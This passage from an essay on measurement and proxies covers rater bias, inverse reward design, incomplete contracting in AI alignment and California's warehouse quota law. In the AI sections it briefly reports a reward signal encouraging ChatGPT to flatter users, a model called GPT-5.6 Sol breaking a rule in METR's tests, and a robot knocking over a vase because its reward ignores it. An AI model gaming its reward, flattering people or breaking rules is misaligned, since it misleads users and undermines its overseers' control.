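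A supervisor can notice that a baker is patient with apprentices even if no record shows it. Manheim suggests combining numbers with such judgements. For example, programmers who review one another's work are unlikely to praise a colleague for quickly writing code that nobody else can maintain. But workers can flatter their reviewers, and colleagues competing for a fixed pool of bonuses have a reason to mark one another down.

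Ratings often depend more on the rater than on the worker's performance. In *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) examined ratings of about 4,500 managers by their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. Raters' individual habits explained 62% of the variation in one group of managers and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance explained 21% and 25%. The ratings were meant to help managers develop, and might have been less honest if pay had depended on them.

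Averaging several ratings helps if the raters' errors are unrelated. If performance accounts for 21% of the variation in single ratings, it would account for about half of the variation in the average of four raters' scores. Averaging would not remove a prejudice that all four share.

In *Principals as Agents* (2005), Jacob, who had helped detect the cheating in Chicago, and Lefgren compared head teachers' ratings of their teachers with pupils' test gains. The heads were good at identifying the teachers whose pupils gained most and least, but much worse at distinguishing those in the middle. They also systematically underrated male teachers and those without permanent contracts. Because the study used test gains as its standard, it can't show how well heads recognise what tests miss, such as curiosity or good conversation.

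Managers can also ask workers which measures to drop, as the German bakery chain did with its checklists. Staff know how long a form takes and whether anyone uses it. But they may want to drop a measure because it exposes bad work, so the chain was sensible to keep checking sales, shrinkage and service.

Giving people more discretion may have benefits beyond removing forms. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) compare independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects in Nigeria with how each organisation managed its civil servants. They report that organisations that gave staff more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. This is a correlation, and organisations may monitor staff more closely because they are failing.

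### Treating a target as a clue

When the owner asked for 120 loaves an hour, she had in mind an ordinary day with working ovens. A good employee would treat the number as evidence of what she wants and, if an oven broke, would not send out raw bread to reach it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) try to give a machine a similar rule.

Their robot treats the reward its designer wrote as an observation, and asks which true goals would have led someone to write it for the setting they had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

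P(true goal | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true goal) × P(true goal)

In their example, a designer plans for a map with grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward that makes the robot prefer the paths. The robot then has to cross a map that also contains lava. The reward includes no penalty for lava, so a robot that took it literally would walk straight through the lava.

Suppose the robot loses 4 points by taking the detour around the lava. It initially assigns a 5% probability to losing 100 points by crossing the lava and a 95% probability to losing nothing. The original map had no lava, so the designer would have written the same reward in either case. The reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the probability stays at 5%. Crossing has an expected loss of 5 points, which is more than the 4 points lost on the detour, so the robot takes the detour. The researchers' own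 robot was even more cautious, because it judged each route by the worst of several plausible rewards. The designer did think about grass, so the penalty for grass is good evidence that she wanted the robot to avoid it.

The method worked in small simulated worlds, but a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't consider will also avoid a new bridge that would have saved time. It could ask a person, though frequent questions would remove much of the benefit of having a robot.

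The method also assumes that the stated reward works well in the setting its designer had in mind. But ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal encouraged flattery in ordinary conversations, the setting OpenAI had planned for. Treating a reward as a clue helps much less when the designer misjudged the conditions she knew about than when conditions change.

### What fills the gaps in a contract?

Employers have always had to give incomplete instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that contracts leave things out because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking of every case takes a lot of effort. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield ask why incomplete instructions usually cause less trouble with people than they might with machines.

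"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" describes a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its way, the robot knocks it over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows that people disapprove of breaking things, and that her employer could dismiss her or go to court. A judge would treat reasonable care as an implied term of the contract. The written terms work because social norms and legal institutions supply the terms the contract leaves out.

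Language models have read a lot about such norms, so they could supply some of the missing terms. But a model can break a rule it has read, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Norms restrain workers partly because they want to keep their jobs and their colleagues' respect. A model has no wages to lose, and whatever restrains it must come from its training or from controls people place around it.

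Developers also write general standards, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave and which instructions should take priority. A human or AI judge can apply such a document to cases its writers did not foresee. But if developers train a model on an AI judge's scores, those scores become another proxy.

Courts decide after the event, when they can examine what happened. The closest equivalent for AI is to have people with relevant experience review a sample of a model's work, as METR did with software maintainers. Courts can also hold the developer responsible for damage, which gives it a reason to look for gaps in its instructions. Both methods are slow, and a developer may deploy a model to millions of people before a reviewer or a judge sees the first serious case.

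### Legal limits on warehouse quotas

A law can leave a measure in place and limit what an employer may sacrifice to raise it. Suppose the law stopped quality and teaching in the four-attribute bakery from falling below 4. Maximising output and low waste would then leave the bakery worth about 19.7, instead of 14.1. An inspector would only have to check whether each attribute had reached 4, which is easier than giving it an exact score. A floor of 2 would be too low, because the bakery would end up worth 17.6, slightly less than the 18 it started with.

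California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, took effect in January 2022. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *AB 701 Legislative Report* explains that it covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers must tell each worker in writing how many tasks she must complete in a given time and what may happen if she doesn't. A quota is unlawful if it prevents her from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. The time allowed for using the toilet must include reasonable time to walk there and back.

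A worker who believes a quota caused such a violation can request 90 days of her own speed data. An employer that punishes a worker within 90 days of her using certain rights under the law has to prove that it was not retaliating, according to Brightmine's *New California Law Aims to Curb Warehouse Production Quotas*.

Disclosing a quota makes it easier to check whether it leaves time to work safely. A picker and an inspector can work out how many items the picker loses by fetching a step stool, but they need to know the quota to tell whether she can make the trips and still meet it. The case for disclosure conflicts with the case for secret measures, because a worker can't challenge a standard she hasn't seen.

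During the law's first year, the California Labor Commissioner's Office received 168 reports of violations. Of these, 93 alleged that a quota prevented workers from following safety rules, and 68 alleged that an employer had not disclosed a quota. The office wrote to 1,105 employers and received 361 replies. Its investigators visited 654 employers. The office also had to report on quotas at warehouses with high injury rates, but did not yet have the data.

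The largest known case began in May 2024, when the office cited Amazon for failing to give workers written quotas at two warehouses east of Los Angeles. 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* puts the fine at $100 per violation, or $5,901,700 in total. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that the violations affected nearly 3,000 workers, so the fine comes to about $2,000 per worker. CalMatters (2024) reported that the state has also cited other companies, including the food distributor Sysco and the retailer Dollar General.

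Amazon appealed, saying it has no fixed quotas and compares workers with their colleagues. The state answered that a quota is any speed a worker must reach to avoid discipline. One worker said at a press conference that she had received a written warning for missing her target by 1%, though she didn't know what the target was, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California hits Amazon with fines under warehouse worker law* (2024). If Amazon's argument succeeds, other employers could avoid disclosure by ranking their staff. The appeals were likely to take years, and nobody seems to have reported a decision by late 2026.

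The case concerns disclosure, so it doesn't test the law's ban on quotas that make safe work impossible. That ban may be harder to enforce, because Amazon could argue that a worker had time to fetch the stool and chose not to, and the state would have to show that the required pace prevented her.

States including New York, Oregon and Washington later passed similar laws. In a letter of 3 November 2026, New York's Labor Department said it was investigating Amazon's JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island, which employs about 6,000 people. Irizarry Aponte, in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse*, quotes a worker there who had heard from supervisors that the rate was 150 items an hour, but had seen managers call 250 the "new normal". Amazon says it complies with the law.

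A safety campaigner called the investigation the first major test of New York's rules. The quota law limits fines to $3,000 for each repeat violation, and campaigners doubt that this will deter a company of Amazon's size. A second New York law, passed in 2025, requires warehouses to identify and reduce the risk of injuries from lifting and repetitive movement. It directly regulates the part of the job that quotas don't measure, so an employer can't comply just by telling workers their quota.

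No published study seems to have tested whether any of these laws reduced injuries. Jefferson Public Radio reported that in 2023, the second year of California's law, the two warehouses that the state later cited had 6.3 and 8.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, against a state average of 4.8. Without figures from before the law, these rates don't show whether the law helped. Amazon says its recordable injury rate fell by 43% worldwide after 2019, but that figure includes years before the law and many places without one.

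Researchers could compare how injury rates changed in California and in states without such a law, or compare warehouses just above and just below 100 workers. American employers already report injuries for individual warehouses, so much of the data exists. Researchers would also need medical or compensation records, because the recorded rate can fall even when no fewer people are hurt.
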